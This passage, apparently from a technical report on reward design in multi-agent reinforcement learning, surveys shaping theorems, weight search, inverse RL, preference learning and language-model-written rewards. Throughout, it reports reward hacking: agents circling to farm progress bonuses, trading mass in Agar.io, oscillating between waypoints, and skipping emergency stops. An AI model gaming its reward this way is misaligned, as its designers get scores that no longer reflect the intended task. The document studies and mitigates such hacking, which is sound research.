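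Features also help in proving guarantees about the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the true return is a weighted sum of known features, the total loss of a more exploratory version grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The version they tested lacks this guarantee, and in most of the tests the true reward wasn't a weighted sum of features that a designer would be likely to know.

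Another approach keeps the written reward but limits how far the agent may stray from trusted behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* penalises a policy for visiting states and taking actions at different rates from a reference policy. Liu and colleagues go further and train the agent against the worst reward that still has a correlation of r with the written one on the reference policy's behaviour. They prove that the true improvement over the reference policy is at least

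r × G − √(1 − r²) × D

where G is the gain in written reward and D grows as the agent's behaviour moves away from the reference. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and G = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 1.6 − 0.6D, which is positive only while D is below about 2.7. The guarantee also covers only states and actions that the reference policy visits. A version that assumes a weighted sum of known features narrows the range of worst cases, and both versions beat the earlier method's worst-case results across five tasks.

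Penalising a policy for departing from trusted behaviour can also block improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested in small grid worlds whether any penalty strength would favour a policy trained on the true reward over both the cautious starting policy and a policy that hacked the written reward. In many cases none did, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement.

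*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead reduces the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree about it or when the people who rated it disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in the tests. The method assumes that a reward is most likely to be wrong where disagreement is greatest. In the warehouse, though, everyone might agree on the values of coverage and collisions but forget energy, and there would then be no disagreement to show that the reward was incomplete.

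Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the reward repeatedly during training. At each stage, the designer rewards the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, then revises the reward before the agent has changed the world very much. They prove that this leads to steady improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up. With several learners, the designer would also have to keep up with how the agents adapt to one another.

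*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) is an exception to the single-agent focus because it concerns cooperating agents. It measures the incentives that a candidate reward creates and uses the results to repair it, without restricting the reward to a particular form. This approach seems better suited to problems like the jam at the doorway. The methods based on a reference policy are harder to extend to teams. An agent that keeps its policy close to a trusted one can still reach unfamiliar states when its teammates change theirs, so the whole team would need to stay close to a trusted joint policy.

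## Shaping rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

When agents earn a sound reward too rarely to learn from it, designers often add a shaping reward, which is a bonus for progress. The agents may then pursue the bonus instead of the goal. Potential-based shaping defines the bonus in a way that avoids this. Unlike most methods for repairing a reward, it is supported by a theorem that covers games with several learners.

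### Farming a bonus for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it collected the reward repeatedly by riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a numerical example of the problem. An agent loses 1 point per step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. The same numbers can be applied to a loop of three states, in which a robot is far from the goal, at a middle distance or near it. From the near state, the robot can either enter the goal or return to the far state.

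Potential-based shaping gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the far, middle and near states have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and the goal has 0.

| Move | Plain bonus, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to middle | +3 | +3 | +2.7 |
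| Middle to near | +3 | +3 | +2.4 |
| Near to far | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Whole lap | +6 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, a lap earns 6 points and loses 3 to step penalties, so the robot gains 3 points for each extra lap before it enters the goal. Without discounting or a time limit, it can always score more by doing another lap before finishing. It could also go back and forth between far and middle, gaining 1 point per round trip.

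With the potential-based bonus, the robot loses on the way back everything it gained on the way out. A lap now leaves it 3 points down because of the penalty for its steps, so it does best to head straight for the goal. When γ is 0.9, later moves count for less, and the bonuses for the lap still cancel, since 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0. Subtracting regrown shields removes the gain from the StarCraft shield cycle in much the same way.

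### Why the equilibria stay the same

Over three moves, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ₀₁ − Φ₀₀) + γ(γΦ₀₂ − Φ₀₁) + γ²(γΦ₀₃ − Φ₀₂) = γ³Φ₀₃ − Φ₀₀

where Φ₀₀ is the potential of the starting state and Φ₀₃ that of the last one. Everything in between cancels, whichever route the agent took, and the same happens over any number of moves. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the last state has a potential of 0, or if the game never ends and discounting shrinks the last term to nothing, the total is −Φ₀₀. The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking as it was.

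*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved the result for a single agent and traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses that lacked this form. The result extends to games because, when the policies of all other agents are fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem, and shaping does not change its best responses. This is true of every agent, so the shaped game and the original game have the same Nash equilibria.

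*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves the theorem with this telescoping argument. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves it with a different argument and lets each agent have its own potential. "General-sum" means the agents' rewards need not add up to zero, so the theorem covers mixed games.

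Lu and colleagues also prove a converse. If a bonus depends on the states before and after a move but lacks the potential-based form, there may be a game whose equilibrium it changes. Their construction needs only three states and one player with a real choice. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly, which earns 1.5 points, or through B, which earns nothing. A bonus of 3 for every move, without discounting, raises the direct route to 4.5 and the detour to 6, so the agent now prefers the detour. A potential-based bonus would add the same amount, Φ(C) − Φ(A), to both routes. Other bonuses can still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged, but the designer has to check that game.

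### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping does not fix a flawed reward. In tag, a potential that rose as the predators approached the prey would help them learn to chase, but they would still gain 10 for every touch, so they would benefit from prolonging contact. Shaping may therefore help with learning traps, but not with reward hacking.

Even when the reward is sound, shaping doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one agent first chooses between a safe option worth 9 points and a risky one. If it chooses the risky one, both agents pick a or b and receive 10 points for a match or −10 for a mismatch. The safe option and a match are both equilibria, but a mismatch isn't, because the first agent could have played safe instead. The agents trained for 100,000 episodes in each of 100 runs.

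| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Agents matched 72% of the time |
| Potential that rises towards a match | Agents matched 100% of the time |
| Potential that rises towards a mismatch | Agents played safe |
| Plain bonus for reaching a mismatch | Agents mismatched |

As the theorem predicts, the misleading potential never made the agents settle on a mismatch, but it led them to the worse of the two equilibria. The plain bonus gave 10 points for taking the risk and another 30 for a mismatch. A mismatch then earned 30 in total and a match only 20, so the bonus created a new equilibrium.

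Devlin and Kudenko explain the effect by proving that shaping is equivalent to using the potentials as a learner's initial estimates of how good each state is. These estimates steer early exploration. A lone learner that keeps exploring can eventually correct them, but in a group, the others adapt to its early behaviour, and all of them may settle on their strategies before it corrects its estimates. Designers can use this influence deliberately. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* used shaping in RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, to encourage players to keep a minimum distance from teammates and take on specific roles.

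The theorem also requires the shaping formula and the learner to use the same discount factor. Suppose the robot in the loop discounts at 0.95 but the designer uses γ = 1 in the formula. A lap then earns 3 + 0.95 × 3 − 0.9025 × 6, or about 0.44, instead of 0. Apart from a constant, the mismatch adds a bonus equal to 5% of the potential of every state the agent enters, so it rewards staying where the potential is high.

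Shaping can also change which behavior is optimal if final states have nonzero potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, and with γ at 0.9, the shaped rewards are 109 and 900, so the agent chooses the state that gives no reward. Setting the potential to 0 whenever an episode ends solves the problem, including when it ends at a time limit, as in the particle environments. In a game, a nonzero final potential can create a new equilibrium. If episodes of the letter game ended on a mismatch that kept a potential of 30, mismatching would be worth −10 + 30 = 20 without discounting, twice as much as matching.

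### A factory's requirements as reward terms

*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) used differences in potential to train agents to follow a factory's rules as well as finish its work. In the simulation, up to eight agents carry items around a 5 × 5 grid of machines. Each item needs four processing tasks, in two groups of two, before the agent takes it to the exit. Most cells hold only one agent, so agents compete for machines and for room to pass. Training lasted 5,000 episodes of at most 50 steps.

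The potential was a weighted sum of running counts, and the reward at each step was the change in that sum.

| Event | Change in potential |
|---|---|
| Finishing a task | +1 |
| Each time step | −0.1 |
| Operating a machine | −0.2 |
| Trying to move where there is no path | −0.1 |
| Colliding with another agent | −0.4 |
| Ignoring an emergency stop | −1 |

Ritz and colleagues compared several versions of the reward, measuring rule violations and the number of steps until every agent had finished. The basic version had only the terms for tasks and time, while the full version had all six terms. A staged version began with the terms for tasks, time and paths and added the others during training. A sparse version gave 5 points for a completed item and nothing for single tasks, and agents trained on it didn't learn the job.

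| Test | Rule violations | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, full reward | Fewer than with the basic reward | About the same as with the basic reward |
| 8 agents, full reward | Fewer than with the basic reward | Longer than with the basic reward |
| 8 agents, staged reward | Nearly as few as with the full reward | Shorter than with the full reward, in one case close to the basic reward |
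| 6 agents with emergency stops, full reward | No ignored stops, few other violations | Not finished within 50 steps |
| 6 agents with emergency stops, staged reward | Few of any kind | Finished in reasonable time |

Of the three learning algorithms tested with eight agents, independent DQN, which trains each agent on its own reward, benefited most from the staged reward and came close to the basic reward's speed. VDN and QMIX, which train the agents on a common reward, gained less speed. When Ritz and colleagues tested penalties one at a time with four agents, small ones were enough to reduce path violations and misuse of machines, but reducing collisions took a larger one. The larger the machine penalty, the more it slowed the agents down.

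Most of these violations were failures of learning. A machine of the wrong type leaves the item unchanged, and an agent that tries to enter a full cell stays where it is, so neither mistake benefits the agent. Ignoring an emergency stop saves time, and under the basic reward it would be reward hacking. Under the full reward, the penalty for a violation is ten times the penalty for waiting one step. The full and staged rewards end with the same terms, so the full-reward agents seem to have failed to finish in the emergency test because the penalties discouraged exploration before the agents had learned the job.

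Except in the emergency test, the shaping used γ = 1.0 while the agents learned with 0.95, so the theorem didn't apply. With γ = 1.0, the change in a running count is the weight of what just happened, so this is an ordinary feature-based reward. Ritz and colleagues also left out any separate base reward, so there was no original game whose equilibria the shaping could preserve. The agents couldn't collect the task reward repeatedly anyway, because a finished task couldn't be reopened.

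For the emergency test, Ritz and colleagues set both discount factors to 1.0 and gave the end of each episode a potential of 0. Taken literally, this cancels the entire reward, because the telescoping sum is 0 for every policy. The agents may have learned anyway because the cancellation came all at once at the end, where they could hardly connect it to earlier actions. The team infers from this test that the mismatch in the other experiments had a negligible effect, but they didn't run the same task with and without the mismatch.

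### Shaping advice in the particle environments

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied shaping to tag, cooperative navigation and physical deception. They first made the rewards sparse, so that agents scored only for events such as reaching a landmark or touching the prey. For navigation, their simpler potential was

Φ = α exp(−β × total distance)

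where the total adds up each agent's distance from a landmark assigned to it, and α and β are positive constants. With both set to 1, a total distance of 2 has a potential of 0.14, a distance of 1 has 0.37, and full coverage has 1. Without discounting, agents that close the distance from 2 to 1 gain 0.23 and lose it again if they retreat. Tag's optional distance bonus, by contrast, keeps rewarding the prey at every step for being far away.

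Assigning the landmarks also removes a coordination problem. Three agents can cover three landmarks in six ways, and the potential steers them towards one, though not necessarily the one with the shortest routes. Xiao and colleagues report that without assignments, agents might head for different landmarks at different times.

In navigation, agents with only the sparse reward didn't learn to cover any of the landmarks, while those with shaping learned to cover all of them. In physical deception, shaped agents learned to split up and cover the landmarks, and their rewards fluctuated less during training. A version of shaping that also considered whether an agent was moving in the right direction had the highest average score over the last 1,000 episodes in all three games. A rival method, IRCR, scored lowest in each. It spreads an episode's reward evenly over all its steps, so the step when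 a predator touches the prey gets no more credit than any other.

Xiao and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than the equilibrium theorem, namely that training with shaping ends close to a point where no small change in a policy would improve the original return. How close depends on how accurately the critic estimates returns. Their printed algorithm sets the final state's estimated value to 0 but not its potential. A nonzero final potential would reward agents for ending near their landmarks, which is harmless in navigation but might not be in other tasks.

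### Learning the shaping reward

Choosing a good potential is difficult in a complicated environment. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) instead trains a network to produce a reward at every step. The network learns from pairs of short recordings to give more reward to the one that scored higher under the original sparse reward. The agents then train on the learned reward alone.

Abboud and Gal prove that this preserves the Nash equilibria if, for each agent and any fixed policies of the others, the learned reward ranks all possible courses of play in the same order as the original. The proof assumes that nothing in the environment is random. It would fail otherwise, because two rewards that rank outcomes in the same order can rank their averages differently. Suppose one action always earns 5 and another earns 0 or 9 with equal odds, an average of 4.5. Changing the 9 to 20 keeps the order of the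 three outcomes but raises the second action's average to 10, making it the better choice.

The learned reward may not meet the ranking condition either. In the main experiments, the environment gave a reward only every 20 steps, but the recordings were 16 steps long, so some recordings contained no reward to compare.

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles, where each agent receives a new destination whenever it reaches its current one. A planner computes a route, and the agent earns 0.01 for each waypoint it enters. They compared ARMS with unshaped training and with a potential based on the distance to the destination. The table gives the total original reward during training with IPPO, in which each agent learns separately.

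| Agents | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

ARMS collected far more reward. With 16 agents, its lead over the distance potential grew from about 650 points when the environment gave rewards every 10 steps to about 900 when it gave them every 30. ARMS had no advantage when the environment gave rewards at every step. The distance potential may have helped so little because it ignored obstacles, so an agent lost shaping reward when it had to go around a wall.

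However, Abboud and Gal found that agents could "hack" the waypoint reward by moving back and forth, which earned a small reward about half the time, so a high reward didn't mean that the agents were reaching their destinations. The waypoint reward is a plain bonus for progress, like the one that kept the bicycle circling. The next table converts Abboud and Gal's throughput figures for ARMS with IPPO into the total number of destinations the agents reached in a 256-step episode.

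| Agents | Low exploration | High exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 30.2 |

An agent with a clear route can enter a waypoint at almost every step and earn about twice as much as one that moves back and forth. For that agent, moving back and forth is a learning trap, which fits the finding that more exploration helped. On a crowded map, where agents block one another, traveling toward the destination earns less, and moving back and forth could become a true exploit. Preserving the original equilibria would then preserve the exploit too. Abboud and Gal give throughput figures only for ARMS, so we can't tell from the rewards in the other two conditions how many destinations those agents reached.

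With high exploration, ARMS agents also collided less on 50 maps they hadn't seen. Groups of 32 agents had 4.3 collisions per step, compared with 6.6 for the distance potential and 7.8 without shaping. Part of that difference could come from agents travelling less and so meeting less often.

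## Choosing the weights: random search, evolution and demonstrations

Potential-based shaping leaves the rest of the reward as the designer wrote it, and a single weight that is slightly wrong can make a reward hackable. Most of the weights in the games described so far are round numbers picked by hand, such as 10 for a touch or 200 for a victory. Inverse reward design treats these numbers as evidence of what the designer meant. Other methods find the weights by trying many values, evolving them, or inferring them from good play or a judge's comparisons.

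### Random weights as a detour

Tang and colleagues change the weights only temporarily. Their method, reward randomisation, has three steps:

1. Draw many random sets of weights and train a separate group of agents on each.
2. Let every group play the original game, and keep the group that earns the most under the original reward.
3. Train that group further on the original reward.

The detour helps when the original reward favours good behaviour but training rarely finds it, as in the Stag Hunt. Suppose hunting stag together is worth 4 to each hunter and hunting hare together is worth 1. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter loses 10. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it with probability above 11/12. If each hunter starts with a random probability of choosing stag, both start below that threshold 84% of the time, and ordinary training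 then leads both to hare. Training therefore finds the better outcome in at most 16% of runs. With a loss of 100 instead of 10, it does so in at most 2%.

With random payoffs, the size of that loss no longer matters. If a designer draws all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1, stag is better whatever the partner does in a quarter of the games. In another quarter, matching the partner is best, and on average half the starting points lead to stag. One run therefore ends with both players hunting stag about three times in eight, so the probability that N runs all miss this outcome is about 0.625^N. Tang and colleagues prove a similar bound of at most 0.6^N. With either figure, ten runs all miss it less than 1% of the time.

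Tang and colleagues tested the method in Monster-Hunt, where two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid with two apples and a monster that walks towards the nearest agent. The original weights are 5 for catching the monster together, 2 for an apple and −2 for meeting the monster alone. If an agent had to choose between the monster and an apple, the monster would be the better choice only if its partner joined it more than 57% of the time. With weights of 5, 0 and 0, the monster is the better choice if there is any chance the partner will join.

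The weights 5, 0 and 2, for example, often produced teamwork, even though they reward an agent for meeting the monster alone. The agents usually learned to stand together on one square and wait for the monster. Occasionally they learned the best strategy, which is to meet first and then walk towards the monster together. After further training on the original weights, the agents always learned the best strategy. They earned clearly more than agents trained with six other methods, including one that shared the reward between the two agents and several that encouraged exploration.

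Random search can also make agents better at exploiting a faulty reward. In the online game Agar.io, players control cells that gain mass by eating smaller ones. Tang and colleagues' version has two learning agents and small scripted cells that run away. The agents can work together to surround these cells, but the larger agent may then eat the smaller one. The team randomised two weights, one on eating the other agent and one on sharing reward, and tested the game with and without a penalty for losing mass.

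| Average original reward | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel training runs on the original reward | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Best agents from random weights | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| The same agents after further training | 4.3 | 8.9 |

Without the penalty, an agent that eats 10 units of its partner's mass gains 10 points and the partner loses none. If the partner later eats 10 units back, the pair has earned 20 points without gaining any mass. Some agents learned to do this by taking turns splitting off parts of themselves for each other to eat. Tang and colleagues named the strategy Perpetual, after the perpetual motion machine. The highest-scoring agents combined it with joint hunting, and they ate each other's mass more than twice as often as agents from the parallel runs.

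Tang and colleagues were looking for varied strategies and present this one as a discovery. If a designer wants the agents to gain mass, however, agents that exchange it are farming the reward, much as the StarCraft agents farmed shields. These agents also hunted together, which agents from the parallel runs almost never did, so not all of the 8.9 points came from exchanges. The penalty for lost mass removes the incentive to make exchanges, because an exchange then adds nothing to the pair's total reward.

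The last step of the method can also undo good behaviour that the original reward doesn't support. Suppose the two robots at the doorway learned to take turns when trained with random weights. The second step would keep that pair for its higher score, but in the last step, further training on the original reward would lead both robots to push in.

### Weights that evolve

When the real goal is a simple result, such as winning a match, designers can use that result to choose which weights to keep. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents this way in Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player takes 4,500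 actions per match, and agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing.

The game's own points are a ready-made alternative. A player gets 6 for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying a flag, and 1 each for picking up a flag, returning one, or tagging any other opponent. Seven other events, including a capture by the opponents, are worth nothing by default. A player whose team loses 6–5 gets at least 25 points from its team's captures, compared with 5 or 6 for a player whose team wins 1–0.

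Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent its own weights for all 13 events and trained at two levels. At the inner level, each agent used reinforcement learning to increase its weighted, discounted total. At the outer level, 30 agents played with and against one another, and the team used the results to estimate how likely each was to beat another. A clearly weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy and event weights. Each copied weight had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

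The designers still chose the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. That decision set the sign of each starting weight, so only its size was random, and changing a weight by 20% can't turn a reward into a penalty.

To compare versions of the agent, Jaderberg and colleagues had pairs of identical agents collect flags without any opponents.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
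| Against copies of itself, default points | 9 |
| In a population, default points | 14 |
| In a population, evolved weights | 23 |
| In a population, evolved weights, two-speed memory | 37 |

The agents that scored 14 and 23 differ only in their rewards, so the gap between their scores is the best measure of what the evolved weights added. The test measures flag collecting, not winning, but the agent with evolved weights also earned higher ratings in full matches. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) show in *Capture the Flag* that the full agent overtook strong human players after about 180,000 training games, while the agent trained against itself on default points never reached their level. Those two agents differ in their training population and memory as well as their reward.

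Early in training, agents had a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. Later that weight fell, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled, and the agents spent more time defending their base.

Evolution removes an exploit of the inner reward only if the exploit loses matches. An agent that chases opponents for tagging points while they take its flag will lose, and a copy of a better agent will replace it. But a team that is three flags ahead can spend the last minute collecting tags without changing the result, so evolution doesn't select against this. Evolution would even favour an exploit of the environment that helped agents win. Selection by match results would not have discouraged agents from using the sky to find their way, which Jaderberg and colleagues prevented by rotating each indoor map at random.

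The population can also remove only the weaknesses that its own members exploit. After practising for six hours against a pair of trained agents on one map, two professional game testers could win consistently by studying the agents' usual routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time.

### Inferring a reward from good play

When no final score is trustworthy, a designer may still be able to demonstrate good play. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that explains recorded behaviour. Most earlier methods for several agents assumed a particular kind of game or a reward that was a weighted sum of known features. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced MA-AIRL, which drops these assumptions and represents each agent's reward with a neural network. As a result, nobody can read and compare the reward's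 weights as they could with known features.

For each agent, MA-AIRL trains a policy together with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's moves from the expert's. The policy earns reward for moves that look like the expert's. One part of the discriminator estimates the reward, while another absorbs any potential-based shaping. Without this split, the estimated reward could include shaping, because shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged and so doesn't show in the experts' behaviour.

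In the tests, the experts were agents trained on the actual rewards of three particle environments. The method received 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps each. The table shows how closely the rewards recovered by this method and by a rival, MA-GAIL, correlated with the actual ones. Linear correlation measures how close the relationship between the two rewards is to a straight line, and rank correlation measures how similarly they order the episodes.

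| Game | Correlation | MA-AIRL | MA-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | Linear | 0.882 | 0.556 |
| | Rank | 0.934 | 0.792 |
| Cooperative communication | Linear | 0.848 | 0.612 |
| | Rank | 0.936 | 0.879 |
| Keep-away, average of both agents | Linear | 0.694 | 0.445 |
| | Rank | 0.721 | 0.538 |

In navigation, MA-GAIL's linear correlation started high and fell sharply during training, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. MA-GAIL also uses a discriminator, but doesn't separate a reward from it. The better MA-GAIL's policy imitates the expert, the harder it is for the discriminator to tell their moves apart. Eventually it scores every move 0.5, which carries no information about the reward.

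MA-GAIL's agents nevertheless played well. In navigation, their average return was −53, close to the experts' −43 and MA-AIRL's −48, and far above the −391 of random agents. Close imitation is therefore weak evidence that the recovered reward is right, which matters if the designer wants to train new agents on it. Even a correlation of 0.882 leaves 22% of the variation in the actual reward unexplained, and new agents would have an incentive to seek out situations that the recovered reward overvalues.

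The method also carries over the demonstrators' faults. If predators in tag had learned to prolong contact, a reward that explained their behaviour would have to favour prolonged contact. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, write that MA-AIRL needs a lot of data and had been tested only with small numbers of agents.

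### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

More data wouldn't settle the matter, because many different rewards can fit the same play. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) illustrates this with two hunters who always hunt stag together. The table compares the rewards of the first Stag Hunt in this report with two alternatives from the paper. Hunter A's reward comes first.

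| Choices | Actual reward | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A hare, B stag | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| A stag, B hare | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Both hare | 2, 2 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

All three fit the hunters' behaviour, which shows only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. In alternative 1, stag is better whatever the partner does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Alternative 2 adds an equilibrium in which A takes the hare and B gets −1, since B would get −10 by switching to hare too. A designer who trained new agents on alternative 2 might get this lopsided outcome, even though nobody had demonstrated it.

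In a game, players' returns can differ greatly between equilibria, and a demonstration usually shows only one equilibrium. A single agent's behaviour is also ambiguous, but all its optimal policies earn the same return. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the inferred reward to fit every equilibrium of the original game, but finding even one equilibrium is computationally intractable in general.

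Demonstrators reveal more if they sometimes choose the worse action and do so less often when it would lose them more, because the frequency then indicates the size of the loss. Freihaut and Ramponi produce this behaviour with entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for varied choices and also leaves the game with a single equilibrium. In their Stag Hunt example, this rules out both alternatives, provided the observer knows how strong the bonus is for each hunter. The observer can then learn how stag compares with hare for each choice the partner might make, but not the four payoffs themselves.

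The remaining gap exists because an agent's reward can depend on everyone's actions, while its policy describes only its own. If two agents have five moves each, there are 25 combinations of moves in every state, and an agent's reward may differ for each combination. Its policy shows only how often it makes each of its own five moves. From this, an observer can infer the average reward for a move given what the other agent usually does, but that average changes when the other agent learns to act differently. Freihaut and Ramponi can recover the reward up to a constant in the special case of a zero-sum game where the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action.

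### A judge for every agent

People who can't demonstrate a task may still recognise good play. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, assign each agent a teacher, who watches pairs of short recordings and picks the one in which that agent contributed more. This spares the teacher from judging a whole team at once or comparing agents with different roles. A network then learns a reward for each agent such that

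probability of preferring recording 1 = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the learned returns of the two recordings. Returns of 3 and 2, for example, mean that the teacher prefers the first recording 73% of the time. The method adds up the agents' learned rewards and trains the team on the sum.

Mu and colleagues prove that this leads to a Nash equilibrium under the true team reward. They assume, among other things, that a teacher prefers a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the team's true return. At the doorway, a teacher who counted only robot A's crates would violate this assumption by preferring that A push in.

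Adding the robots' rewards together could still favour taking turns, since the robots deliver 6 crates that way and 4 if A pushes in. But A's teacher compares only A's contributions, so its choices don't show how much A's crates should count relative to B's. If the learned reward per crate were four times as large for A as for B, pushing in would score 16 and taking turns 15. The proof for imperfectly learned rewards assumes that every agent's reward has the same scale. Mu and colleagues also penalise learned rewards that give a teacher's preferred recording a lower team total than the one it rejected. If the teacher is selfish, this penalty would push the team's reward towards favouring selfish behaviour.

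In cooperative navigation, agents trained on comparisons learned slightly more slowly than agents trained on the true reward and ended with a marginally lower return. They did about as well in two other particle environments and in a simulated phone factory. Hand-written rules made the comparisons in these tests, and the rule for navigation scored distances and collisions, the same features as the game's reward. The results show that the method can rebuild a known reward from comparisons, but not how well it would work with human judges. Each round of feedback also required 300 comparisons per agent, which a rule can supply much more easily than a person.

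The choice of method depends on whether the designer already trusts a final score, a set of demonstrations or a judge's comparisons. For tag, reward randomisation and evolution would need a better final score than the touch count, such as the share of episodes in which the predators catch the prey. Inverse reinforcement learning would need recordings of predators that catch prey reliably without prolonging contact. A judge comparing chases would have to recognise that ten steps of contact may be a single catch.

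## Language models as writers of rewards and as players

Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward. They give it the environment's code and a description of the task, and it writes a short program that computes a numerical reward for each step of the game. A learning algorithm trains agents on that reward. The model then reads the results, such as the success rate and the size of each reward term, and revises the program. After a few rounds, the designers keep the version whose agents did best at the actual task.

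The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, in which GPT-4 wrote rewards for 29 simulated robotics tasks. *The End of Reward Engineering* reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. The paper argues that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete in multi-agent learning too, but concedes that there have been few direct demonstrations with several agents.

Rewards written by language models can have familiar faults. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote rewards for a single agent that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One version added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent circled to collect the bonus, as the bicycle-riding program did, and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

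To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues warn the language model when agents collect a high shaped reward but rarely succeed. In this task, the average success rate was 58.3% with rewards written in one attempt and 97.6% with rewards revised using such warnings. Much of the benefit may come simply from telling the model about common faults. When the first prompt already described them, the advantage of revising depended on the task and the model, and none of six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

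### Measuring what a reward favours

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor give the language model measurements that indicate which reward term is at fault and whether the wrong agent is receiving the credit, because a low success rate shows only that the reward has failed.

The main test is Forced Coordination, an Overcooked kitchen divided by a counter. One chef, the supplier, has the onions and dishes, and the other, the cook, has the pots. The cook can start cooking with fewer than three onions, but only a three-onion soup earns the delivery reward of 20, which the two chefs split. The game also has built-in shaping rewards, which go only to the chef who acts: 3 for each ingredient put into a pot, 3 for fetching a dish at a useful moment, and 5 for collecting any cooked soup, even one that earns nothing when delivered.

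To find out which actions a reward favours, a diagnostic program takes a recorded moment of play and simulates the next step twice. In one version, a chef acts while the partner stays still, and in the other, both stay still. The gap is

gap = acting chef's reward for acting − its reward for staying still

The gap should be negative for a worthless soup, but under the built-in shaping it was 0 for starting to cook one and +5 for picking one up.

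The program measures credit in a foraging task where two agents must work together to lift each of three items. It uses the distance from the farther agent to the item that both can reach soonest. Suppose one item is 2 steps from agent A and 9 from agent B, while another is 6 from A and 5 from B. The pair can reach the second item together in 6 steps. If A steps towards the first item and away from the second, that rises to 7, but a hand-written reward for approaching the nearest item still gives A a positive reward. On average, this hand-written reward gave 0.056 for such steps and only 0.031 for steps that brought the pair closer to a common item. With the repaired reward, these averages were −0.010 and 0.086.

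Each reward is a sum of up to 12 named terms, computed from features such as positions, held objects and the contents of the pots. The model, GPT-6.1 Sol, uses the measurements to find and rewrite faulty terms, and it can test a draft in short training runs. The final choice depends only on the task's own score.

Urgun and Gungor compared five ways of choosing the reward, training five new sets of agents on each. The hand-written reward for Overcooked uses the built-in amounts but shares them equally between the chefs. In the Eureka-style condition, the model sees training records but has no tools. In the last two conditions, the model can inspect files, analyse data and run short tests. These two differ only in whether the model receives the measurements and instructions to use them. The second kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, gives each chef a complete set of supplies, and the two share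 the pots.

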